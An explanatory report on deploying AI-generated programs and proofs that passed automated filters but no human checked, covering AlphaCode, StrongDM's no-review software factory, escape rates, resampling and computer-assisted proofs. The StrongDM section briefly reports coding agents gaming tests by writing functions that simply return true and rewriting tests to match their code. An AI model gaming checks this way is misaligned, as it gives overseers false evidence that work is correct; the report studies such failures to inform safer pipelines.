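# Deploying AI outputs that passed automated filters but that no human can confirm

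## How a generate-and-filter pipeline works

A generate-and-filter pipeline produces programs, proofs, molecules or other technical objects. First a *generator*, usually an AI model or a search procedure, produces many candidates. Then a *filter*, an automated check such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects each one. This works well when checking a candidate takes far less work than finding one, because even a generator that is usually wrong can then yield something useful. In the familiar version, a person reviews the candidates that pass the filter. In some pipelines, those candidates go directly to *deployment* without human review. Deployment means any use on which others rely, such as running the program, publishing the proof, listing the molecule in a database, or training another model on the result.

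Behind every filter stands a *specification*, a statement of what the output should do. Somebody has to turn the specification into checks, and the checks usually cover less ground than the specification does. A sorting function shows the gap. Suppose the specification is "return the given numbers in ascending order", and a programmer writes three tests for it. The list 3, 1, 2 must come back as 1, 2, 3. The list 10, −4 must come back as −4, 10. An empty list must come back empty. A model then supplies this function:

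```python
def sort_numbers(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The function passes all three tests. But a Python set holds each value only once, so given 2, 1, 2 the function returns 1, 2. If the numbers were payments, their total would be wrong.

An output is *plausible* if the filter accepted it, and *correct* if it does what people intended over the whole range of use, including inputs that no test covered. The sorting function is plausible but incorrect. A fourth test with a repeated value would have exposed the error, but only a programmer who had already thought about repeated values would have written that test. The specification is also slightly ambiguous, because "in ascending order" leaves open what should happen to duplicates, so correctness has to depend on what people meant as well as what they wrote.

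### AlphaCode: from a million programs to ten

The clearest early example of a generate-and-filter pipeline at scale is AlphaCode, a DeepMind research system built to enter programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes the system. A contest problem is a page or so of English with one or more worked examples of input and output, called example tests. Contestants submit programs, and a server runs each one on a larger set of hidden tests.

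For each problem, AlphaCode's language model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the programs, the researchers put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt and had the model choose its words with a fair amount of randomness. They then ran every program on the example tests. Problems in the validation set had only 1.5 of these tests on average, but the tests removed more than 99% of the programs. For the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, 0.73% of programs passed, or about 7,300 per million. The number varied widely between problems. On about 8% of them, none of the million programs passed, while on many others tens of thousands did.

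AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, but thousands survived the filter. To narrow them down, it used new test inputs from a second model, which the researchers had trained to write inputs from problem descriptions. Nobody knew the right outputs for these inputs, and some inputs were invalid, but they were good enough for sorting programs into clusters that gave identical outputs. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. The researchers guessed that this order worked best because programs can go wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike. By the same reasoning, the method will fail when the generator repeatedly misreads a problem in the same way.

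| Step | Candidates left per problem |
|---|---|
| Write programs | 1,000,000 |
| Keep those that pass the example tests | about 7,300 (average, largest model) |
| Group the survivors by behaviour | about 7,300, now in clusters |
| Take one from each cluster, largest first | at most 10 |

With a million programs per problem, this procedure solved 34.2% of the 117 validation problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the ten submissions passed the hidden tests, so up to nine could be wrong. With a hundred thousand programs per problem, the procedure solved 29.6% of the later problems that the team had set aside for final testing.

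Li and colleagues also measured what the selection steps contributed. When they picked ten programs at random with no filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many programs the model wrote. With filtering and clustering, the solve rate rose from 21.0% at a thousand programs to 34.2% at a million. A perfect selection method would have done much better, because the pool contained correct programs that AlphaCode's selection missed.

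AlphaCode's success therefore depended heavily on the filter. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) estimated that without the example tests the success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants could mostly manage without them. Davis also suspected that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with program length, in which case a 200-line program might take 10<sup>60</sup> samples. Later systems produced long programs by revising a program in response to failed checks instead of generating a new one each time.

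### StrongDM's software factory

AlphaCode was an experiment, and its programs went no further than a contest server. Four years later, StrongDM, which sells tools that control access to companies' servers and databases, described a similar pipeline for production software. The company set up a three-person AI team in July 2025, and its co-founder Justin McCarthy published the team's working method in February 2026. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gave two rules, that humans must not write the code and that they must not review it.

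The generator in this factory is a set of coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run programs and try again in a loop. The team first used ordinary tests as the filter, but this quickly failed. Agents found that a function consisting of `return true` would pass a narrowly written test. They could also rewrite a test stored alongside the code to match the program.

The team moved to what it calls scenarios, which are stories about a user trying to get something done from beginning to end. It often keeps them outside the codebase. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration in October 2025, wrote that the coding agents cannot see the scenarios that will be used to evaluate their work. He compared the arrangement with hiring an outside testing team.

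StrongDM's products connect to outside services, and running such stories against the real ones in thousands of automated trials an hour would hit usage limits and set off abuse alarms. The team therefore had agents build working imitations of Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the method was roughly to give an agent the public documentation of a service's programming interface and have it write a self-contained imitation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, added that the aim was full compatibility with the popular code libraries that customers use to connect to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compared each imitation with the live service until they stopped finding differences.

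The last part is a score called *satisfaction*, the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The team replaced a simple pass or fail with this score because much of the software contains language models and does not behave the same way every time. A language model often does the judging. If it approves 950 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 95%, but any mistakes it makes affect that number.

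McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep back from training. Strictly, a *held-out test* has had no influence on generating or choosing the output. AlphaCode's hidden tests meet this definition because, for any given problem, they played no part in picking the ten programs. StrongDM's scenarios only partly meet it. The agents never read the scenarios, but their results still determine when a program goes back for more changes, since the loop runs until the holdout scenarios pass and keep passing, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*.

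On its company blog, StrongDM left people to supply the intent, the scenarios and the constraints, and summed up the rest as "validation replaces code review". Willison was struck by the choice of product because the software managed user permissions, and security software is among the last things one would expect a team to ship without reading the code. The choice also drew legal commentary, including Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026). McCarthy's account describes the design but includes no satisfaction scores or defect counts, so it doesn't show how well the design worked. McCarthy's benchmark for spending on model usage was at least $1,000 a day for each engineer, which Willison put at $20,000 a month.

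### What became of the factory

The team broke up within months. By early March 2026, the identity-security company Delinea had completed its purchase of StrongDM (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). By June, Taylor and the third member, Navan Chauhan, had left to start their own company, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A*. McCarthy's speaker page on Sched, a conference-schedule site, lists him as founder and chief executive of Diffusion, which works on software factories for "high-consequence settings".

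The ban on human involvement has since softened. Two weeks after the purchase, Yubico (2026), a maker of hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for AI software factories. When an automated workflow reaches a serious step, such as releasing software to production, it stops until a verified person signs with a physical key. The signature proves that a particular person approved the step, but not that they read or understood the code. A member of the original team now also favors checkpoints. navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026) recommends letting obvious changes through automatically and holding risky ones for a person.

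The engineer Addy Osmani calls a pipeline "dark" if it ships code that no human has read, and "lit" if people still read the output before it ships. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) recounts how Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to pin down. The account is secondhand, covers only one team and gives no defect counts, but it describes a problem that built up while nobody was reading the code.

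The general design has spread. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) presents an open-source factory that reproduces reported bugs, writes tested changes and reviews them. The team behind it uses it for much of its daily engineering. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Accidentally in Code, 2026) gives figures for a two-person team that merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. The team consistently spends more on automated testing than on AI. It made eight emergency fixes to live software in August, seven of them for defects, and four in November, one of them for a defect. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed and thought urgent, and a fix made in November may repair a change from an earlier month, so the figures don't show that only one of November's 931 changes was defective.

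### The kinds of filter

Between them, AlphaCode and StrongDM use tests, simulation and a model acting as judge as filters. Two other kinds of filter are common outside software engineering. Chemists often use a learned scorer, a model trained on past measurements to predict a property of a new molecule. Mathematicians can use a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language.

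| Filter | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Runs the candidate on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | Wrong behaviour on inputs that nobody chose |
| Simulation | Runs the candidate in an imitation of its surroundings | Anything the real surroundings do differently |
| Learned scorer | Predicts a property from past examples | Failures among candidates unlike those examples |
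| Model as judge | Has a language model assess the output or its behaviour | Errors the judge would make too, and wrong outputs that look right |
| Proof checker | Verifies that every step follows by the rules of logic | A formal statement that differs from the question people meant |

The proof checker gives by far the strongest assurance because it covers every case that the formal statement covers, though the statement itself may not be the right one. The other four can all accept an output that fails the standard they are supposed to apply.

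Most pipelines stack several filters, which helps to the extent that the filters miss different errors. StrongDM's case shows how they might miss the same ones. Agents wrote both the product and the imitation of Slack it ran against, so if they misread the same page of documentation both times, the product would match the imitation but not Slack itself. Comparing the imitation with the live service guards against this until the service changes. The retrospective on navan.dev lists that drift among the ways a factory goes wrong, along with checks that assert the wrong thing and agents that learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user.

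### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

People commonly calculate a filter's failure rate in two ways, and the results can differ greatly for the same filter on the same day.

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate programs are correct. The *base rate*, the share of correct candidates before filtering, is then 10%. The filter accepts 9 of the 10 correct programs and rejects one, which is a *false negative*. It also accepts 9 of the 90 wrong programs, so its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong candidates it accepts, is 10%. Someone about to deploy the accepted programs needs to know the *escape rate*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Here 9 of the 18 accepted programs are wrong, so the escape rate is 50%.

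Now keep the filter and improve the generator, so that 60 of the 100 candidates are correct.

| Out of 100 candidates | Weaker generator | Better generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 10 | 60 |
| Correct and accepted | 9 | 54 |
| Wrong and accepted | 9 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 9 of 90 = 10% | 4 of 40 = 10% |
| Escape rate | 9 of 18 = 50% | 4 of 58 = 7% |

The filter has the same false positive rate in both columns. The escape rate drops from a half to about a fourteenth only because fewer wrong programs reach the filter. If a filter did well with one generator, errors may therefore still make up a much larger share of the outputs it passes from another generator, or from the same generator on harder problems.

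Published studies do not distinguish between these terms. Li and colleagues, for example, report a "false positive rate" for several sets of programming problems, but they examined programs that had passed the tests and counted how many were wrong. That is an escape rate in this report's terms, and it cannot be compared with a rate whose denominator is all the wrong programs that entered the filter.

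## What it means that no human can confirm an output

People use the phrase "no human can confirm it" for different situations. StrongDM's team could have read its agents' code but had a rule against doing so. A chemist may study a new molecule thoroughly on paper and still not know whether it works, because nobody has made it yet.

An output is *unconfirmed* if no person or group has good reason to think it correct, other than the filter having accepted it. People usually get such a reason by reading the output, working through its logic, or trying it in ways that the filter did not. *No human can confirm* the output if the deployer could not realistically bring together a group able to get such a reason before deployment. Neither definition depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, so an unconfirmed output that passed a very strict filter may be safer to rely on than one a hurried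 reviewer approved.

### Four obstacles to confirmation

| Obstacle | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | StrongDM's code, under its no-review rule | Have someone read it |
| Looking costs too much | Hundreds of software changes a month from a team of two | Read the riskiest changes and a random sample of the rest, hire reviewers, or ship less |
| The output is too long or too hard for any reader | A proof with millions of lines | Run independent checking programs, have people examine those programs and the statement, and look for a shorter version |
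| Only an experiment or years of use will tell | A drug candidate that nobody has made | Run the experiment, and until then keep the use small and reversible |

A deployer has to know what prevents people from confirming an output, because the remedy depends on it. Adding reviewers won't show whether a molecule works if nobody has made it, and a better proof checker is unnecessary for code that a colleague could read.

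The time needed to review outputs can quickly become an obstacle. The two-person software factory described earlier merged 31 changes in April 2026. At half an hour per change, each person could have read half of them in about eight hours that month. By November the generator had become much faster, and the team merged 931 changes that month, or about 22 per person per working day. Reading them at the same speed would have taken each person eleven hours a day.

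Random sampling takes much less work, but it gives evidence about the defect rate, not about any particular change. If 5% of the changes were defective, a random sample of 60 would include at least one defective change about 95% of the time. A careful reader who found none could be fairly confident that the rate was below 5%, but there could still be dozens of defects among the 931 changes.

### A binary, a long proof and an unmade molecule

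A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a *binary*, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Hardly anyone reads binaries, yet many of them count as confirmed in the sense above. A programmer who has read the source code and has good reason to trust the compiler also has good reason to trust the binary. Compilers have bugs, but so many people use the same few compilers that the bugs tend to get noticed. Researchers have formally verified one compiler, CompCert, which *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) lists among the major projects in formal verification.

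A language model that turns English into code differs from a compiler. A programming language has rules that fix what each program should do, so a compiler's translation is either faithful or not. An English request usually leaves open much of what the code should do, and someone who has read only the request knows little about the code.

No single mathematician can check a 900-page proof that draws on nine specialties, but nine experts can check a hundred pages each, so a group can confirm it. The group needs an exact statement of what each part relies on from the others, since otherwise the experts can miss an error in how the parts fit together. The experts must also be very reliable. If each has a 98% chance of being right about their own part, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 83%.

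Whether a human can confirm an output about a molecule that nobody has made depends on the claim. A chemist can confirm on paper that every atom has a permissible number of bonds. Confirming that the molecule binds to its target protein requires someone to make and test it, and confirming that it is safe to take for ten years takes much longer. A database entry that reads "predicted to bind" therefore needs less confirmation than a prescription does.

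### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had their first careful debate about outputs that no human can confirm in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ in colour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later.

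Kempe's proof was wrong, but his strategy was still useful. The strategy is to assume that some maps need a fifth colour and consider the smallest of them. That map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list. For each arrangement on the list, the mathematician shows how to turn a four-colouring of the map without it into a four-colouring of the whole map. If this works for the entire list, the smallest five-colour map cannot exist. Kempe's list was short, and his method failed for a region with five neighbours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made the strategy work by having a computer check a list of 1,936 arrangements, later reduced to 1,482.

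Many mathematicians distrusted the program but worried less about the work people had done. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that about ten thousand cases also had to be examined by hand, and that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work. Opinion seems to have divided partly by age. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, report Appel's recollection that at an early talk at Berkeley, listeners over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 could not believe one that contained 700 pages of hand calculation.

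### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed what a proof is. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, a traditional proof convinces mathematicians, can be written out in a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can look it over and follow it. The four-colour proof was not surveyable because nobody could work through the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians who accepted the result were relying on a machine that they trusted from experience. Tymoczko concluded that computers had brought experiments into mathematics, and that this was the first theorem people knew *a posteriori*, from experience instead of by reasoning alone.

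Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if you cannot follow it, and so is a computer's. Detlefsen and Luker agreed that calculation has an empirical side but saw nothing new in that, because anyone who relies on a long calculation, by hand or by machine, trusts that it went right. Swart answered the complaint that the proof explained nothing by arguing that every proof by exhaustion lists cases and checks them, so if this one fails to explain its theorem, they all do. Prawitz later accepted that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

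Teller's distinction is the most useful of these for deployment because it separates whether an output is correct from whether anyone has established that it is. Most mathematicians who accepted the hand-checked cases had not repeated the work either, which supports Detlefsen and Luker. But Tymoczko was right that people who accept what they cannot survey need evidence that the instrument is reliable, and in 1976 they had little.

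The computer scientist Georges Gonthier later supplied much better evidence. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier points out that running a program again on the same input shows little, because a programming mistake produces the same wrong answer every time. In 2000 Gonthier's team set out to prove formally that part of the code from a simpler 1990s proof was correct. They succeeded, but then had to ask whether they had proved the right thing about the code. To settle that, they had to formalise the whole theorem, which they finished in 2005.

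### The Kepler conjecture

Reviewers struggled even more with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof consisting of a long text and extensive computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they quit from exhaustion. They had checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct every time. In effect they had sampled the proof, which left them strongly convinced but unable to certify it. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission. At about the same time, the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would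 examine how the authors had guarded against errors.

Hales responded to the delay by starting a project to prove the conjecture formally. The project finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and with about half a million lines of proof code, and it showed that the conjecture is true. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant error was in the hardest part of the original text, and Hales had already published a correction. The team had reworked the argument so heavily that it did not claim the original proof was free of error.

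The formal proof left people with far less to check. One item was the kernel of HOL Light, the software that handled most of the proof. Every deduction in HOL Light has to pass through this kernel, which is only a few hundred lines long. The other was the formal statement. It says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number of ball centres within distance *r* of a fixed point is at most

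π*r*³/√18 + *cr*².

A container of radius *r* has the volume of *r*³ balls of radius 1. The first term is π/√18 of that number, or about 74%, the density of the cannonball pyramid. The second term accounts for balls at the edge, which matter less as the container grows. A mathematician can check this statement in minutes.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. Alpöge had produced it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long, written in the formal language Lean, and came with no readable paper. In ordinary prose it would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

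*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how people certified a proof of the hypothesis within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Nobody had to follow the argument to do any of this. The proof is therefore correct but unconfirmed in the sense defined above, because all the reasons for accepting it come from the checkers.

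Humans can check some AI proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a problem about distances between points in the plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Independent mathematicians checked the solution themselves and wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

### How reliably people confirm

*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) measured the consistency of human review, which many people treat as the standard that automated filters fall short of. The study used 189 patches, which are small changes meant to fix a bug, from eight automatic repair tools. Five developers from a group of 35 professionals judged each patch. They compared it with the fix that the project's own programmers had written and said whether the two were equivalent, or answered "I don't know".

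| Verdicts of the five reviewers | Patches (of 189) |
|---|---|
| All five agreed | 118 (62.4%) |
| At least one was unsure, and the others agreed | 37 (19.6%) |
| At least one said correct and another said incorrect | 34 (18.0%) |

Reviewers settled 187 of the patches by majority vote, judging 152 incorrect and 35 correct. But for 12 of those 35, at least one reviewer had judged the patch incorrect. A company that relied on a single reviewer could have got a different answer on those 12 depending on who reviewed them.

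Some of the disagreement came from slips. The researchers asked 11 developers who had voted against the majority to look again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer. The tools' creators, who had judged the same patches earlier, were more lenient than the reviewers. They had accepted 10 patches that the majority rejected, and rejected only 2 that the majority accepted.

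The conditions differed from those in a real pipeline. Having a known good fix to compare with made the task easier, and a pipeline that produces new software has no such fix. But each developer agreed to spend only up to an hour on about 27 patches, or roughly two minutes per patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that comparing patches with a single known fix can reject a patch that solves the problem in a different but valid way.

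Even so, the reviewers noticed many problems that extra automated tests missed. Le and colleagues ran two programs that generate new tests from the known good fix, which together exposed only 51 of the 152 patches that the majority of reviewers had rejected. This counts against using the study to argue for dropping human review.

### Checking and understanding

The developers in that study were checking whether a patch worked, which is different from understanding why it worked. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard described understanding to Fortune (2026) as making something "fit in your brain". Someone who understands a result in this way can work it out again from the underlying idea. If someone says that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard can reject the answer without a calculator, because two odd numbers never have an even product.

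People can follow a proof without knowing whether it is correct, and vice versa. Mathematicians could follow Kempe's argument for eleven years without noticing that it was wrong. The Riemann proof is correct, but Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people understanding, so the Lean code does not qualify. Tymoczko held a similar position, and Teller's reply to it still applies. Even if the code is not called a proof, it establishes that the hypothesis is true.

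Understanding lets people predict how an output will behave outside the tested range. Anyone who understood the sorting function from the previous section could have predicted that it would lose repeated values, although no test had shown this. They could also have repaired it by removing the set. Understanding helped with repair in mathematics too. Heawood saw exactly where Kempe's argument failed, and Kempe's technique of swapping colours remained central to the later proofs.

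Understanding also gives people an explanation they can use elsewhere. In March 2026 six researchers posted another computer proof of the four-colour theorem, with a list of 8,202 arrangements. They studied parts of maps that earlier proofs had ignored, and this led to a faster way to colour a map. The number of steps now grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions, rather than to its square as before. One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof that doesn't use a computer. Gonthier's team found new mathematics while formalising the theorem, because writing out every step forced them to see why the argument worked. When a model writes the formal proof, nobody has to work through the steps in this way.

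How much a deployer loses by not understanding an output depends on the filter. A proof checker covers every case in the statement, so a mathematician could safely build on a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it holds. Tests cover only the inputs someone tried, so understanding the program is often the best reason to expect it to work on others. If nobody understands it at deployment, somebody may have to learn how it works in a hurry, as happened when Dex Horthy's factory failed after four months in which nobody read its code.

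## How likely an output that passed is to be correct

A deployer who cannot confirm an output has to judge it by how often the generator is correct and how often the filter makes mistakes. The earlier worked table combines these two rates by counting cases out of 100, and a short formula does the same for any filter.

Let *p* be the base rate, β the share of correct candidates that the filter accepts, and α the false positive rate. A share *p*β of all candidates is then correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)α is wrong and accepted. Therefore

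P(correct given pass) = *p*β / (*p*β + (1 − *p*)α).

The escape rate is one minus the probability that an output that passed is correct. Suppose a filter receives 100,000 candidates and accepts every correct one (β = 1) but only 1% of the wrong ones (α = 0.01).

| Base rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |
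| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |

The filter catches 99% of wrong candidates in every row. In the last row, wrong candidates are so common that the 1% the filter misses outnumber the correct candidates ten to one.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the same result in terms of odds. Passing a filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by β/α. Here the ratio is 100, so odds of 1 to 999 become 100 to 999. Reducing α therefore usually helps more than raising β. A filter that wrongly rejects half of all correct candidates only halves the odds, and the generator can make up the lost output by producing twice as many candidates. Cutting α from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the odds by ten. The law assumes that, among wrong candidates, the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. Several filters in a row each multiply the odds only if their errors are also independent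 of one another.

Deployers rarely know the base rate, but they know what share of candidates passed. The escape rate can't exceed α divided by that share. For AlphaCode's largest model, 0.73% of programs passed the example tests. If α were 0.5%, meaning the tests passed 0.5% of wrong programs, about two thirds of the programs that passed would be wrong. When the pass rate is this low, wrong outputs can make up most of what passes even if α is small.

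### Trying again until something passes

When a filter rejects a candidate, most pipelines generate another. For a single task, generating another doesn't change the chance that the accepted output is correct. Each attempt has the same chance *s* = *p*β + (1 − *p*)α of passing, and the same chance *p*β of both passing and being correct. The first attempt to pass therefore has a *p*β/*s* chance of being correct, as in the formula above.

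Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that a pipeline delivers a correct output within *N* attempts:

(*p*β/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. More attempts don't raise the first factor, so the product can never exceed it. With a base rate of 0.1% and the filter above, a thousand attempts almost guarantee that something passes, but an output that passes is still only 9% likely to be correct. The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent, which they aren't when an agent reads the error messages and revises its program.

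When tasks vary in difficulty, as they do in real pipelines, resampling does make the accepted outputs worse. Suppose a generator has 100 tasks, with a base rate of 50% on half of them and 0.1% on the other half. The filter is the same as before, and the pipeline delivers the first output that passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Outputs delivered | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
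| 1 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| 100 | 83 | 53 | 31 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 54 | 46 | 54% |

The figures are expected values, rounded separately. With one attempt per task, nearly all the accepted outputs come from easy tasks. By ten attempts the pipeline has finished almost all of the easy tasks, and after that it mainly accepts wrong answers to hard ones. Going from ten attempts to a thousand adds about 4 correct outputs and 41 wrong ones. The number of tasks with a passing output rises from 55 to 100, so someone who looked only at that number might think the pipeline had nearly doubled its success.

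The number of attempts an output took is therefore evidence about whether it is correct. In this example, an output that passes on the first attempt is 97% likely to be correct. If the first nine attempts failed and the tenth passed, the chance is only about 17%, because an easy task would almost certainly have produced a passing output earlier. If a pipeline records the attempt number, its operators can use it to decide which outputs to examine.

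Problems vary widely in difficulty in practice. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solved 27% of attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked the effect with human experts. They grouped maths problems by how many attempts a model needed before a solution passed an automatic check. The experts then re-examined random samples of the passing solutions.

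| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human experts | Wrong, according to the stricter of two AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% |

These are escape rates, although Rao and colleagues call them false-positive rates. Both AI judges' ratings showed the same upward trend as the experts', but the stricter judge found only about half as many errors as the experts did, and the other about a quarter as many. A team that used a model to estimate its own escape rate could therefore get a number that was far too low.

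Rao and colleagues selected solutions to train models on, which counts as deployment in this report. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the trained model's average score on five maths benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, but they also show that solutions found after many attempts are harder to learn from even when correct. The drop is small, and the two causes are hard to separate.

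### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests written by people, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The original tests were the filter, and a program that passed them counted as correct if it also passed the extended tests, which were not used to select it.

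The models ranged from small ones such as Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and CodeGen to Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command family and GPT-4o. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 1,000 from Command Light so that fewer tasks would lack a passing program. On MBPP+ they used 50 per task. They dropped tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, which left 150 in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+.

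The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This limits how much resampling can help, because even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy only reaches the share of its accepted programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would let them match it.

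Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. Some of the errors were ordinary. Code Llama 7B's function for sorting number words dropped repeated values, the same mistake as in the sorting example at the start. CodeGen's function for returning the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, which went undetected because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

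### When to stop trying

Stroebl and colleagues then gave 1 point for a correct program and deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong program that passed. If nothing passed within the allowed number of attempts, the score was zero. Computation carried no penalty, so the only reason to stop was the risk of accepting a wrong program. The researchers shuffled each task's 200 programs 1,000 times and averaged the results.

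With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, and that threshold also matters for deciding whether to deploy at all. When the penalty was low, the results differed between model families. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama and Command, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those two. The researchers could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

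Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B makes the trade-off easy to follow. It divides tasks into two groups and uses values taken from HumanEval+:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 58% | 42% |
| Chance that one attempt is correct | 87% | 13% |
| Chance that the filter accepts a correct program | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that the filter accepts a wrong program | 25% | 25% |
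| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 96% | 37% |

The last row follows from Bayes' formula. If the pipeline makes one attempt per task, 84% of the programs it delivers are correct. With unlimited attempts, the figure falls to 72%. If the loss from a wrong program equals the gain from a correct one, two attempts are best. If the loss is twice the gain, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about five times the gain, it's better not to try.

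The models in this study are old, so we can infer little about current systems from its particular ceilings. The tasks were also short, people wrote the tests, and the researchers did not check whether the models had seen the tests in training. Pipelines in which a model writes its own tests could have higher or lower escape rates. Regardless of these details, a ceiling exists whenever a filter accepts some wrong candidates and the generator simply tries again.

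### Better models can get more errors past the same tests

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs from Stroebl and colleagues, who had measured what share of accepted programs was wrong. Iyengar instead measured what share of wrong programs the tests accepted. This share rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the pattern was almost perfectly regular across 17 models.

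The two findings are compatible. The tests catch a much smaller share of GPT-4o's errors than of Vicuna's, probably because a strong model's wrong programs are near misses, while a weak model's often fail in obvious ways. But GPT-4o also writes far fewer wrong programs, so its escape rate can still be lower. For illustration, if Vicuna's base rate were 10% and GPT-4o's 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, Vicuna's escape rate would be about 12% and GPT-4o's about 3%.

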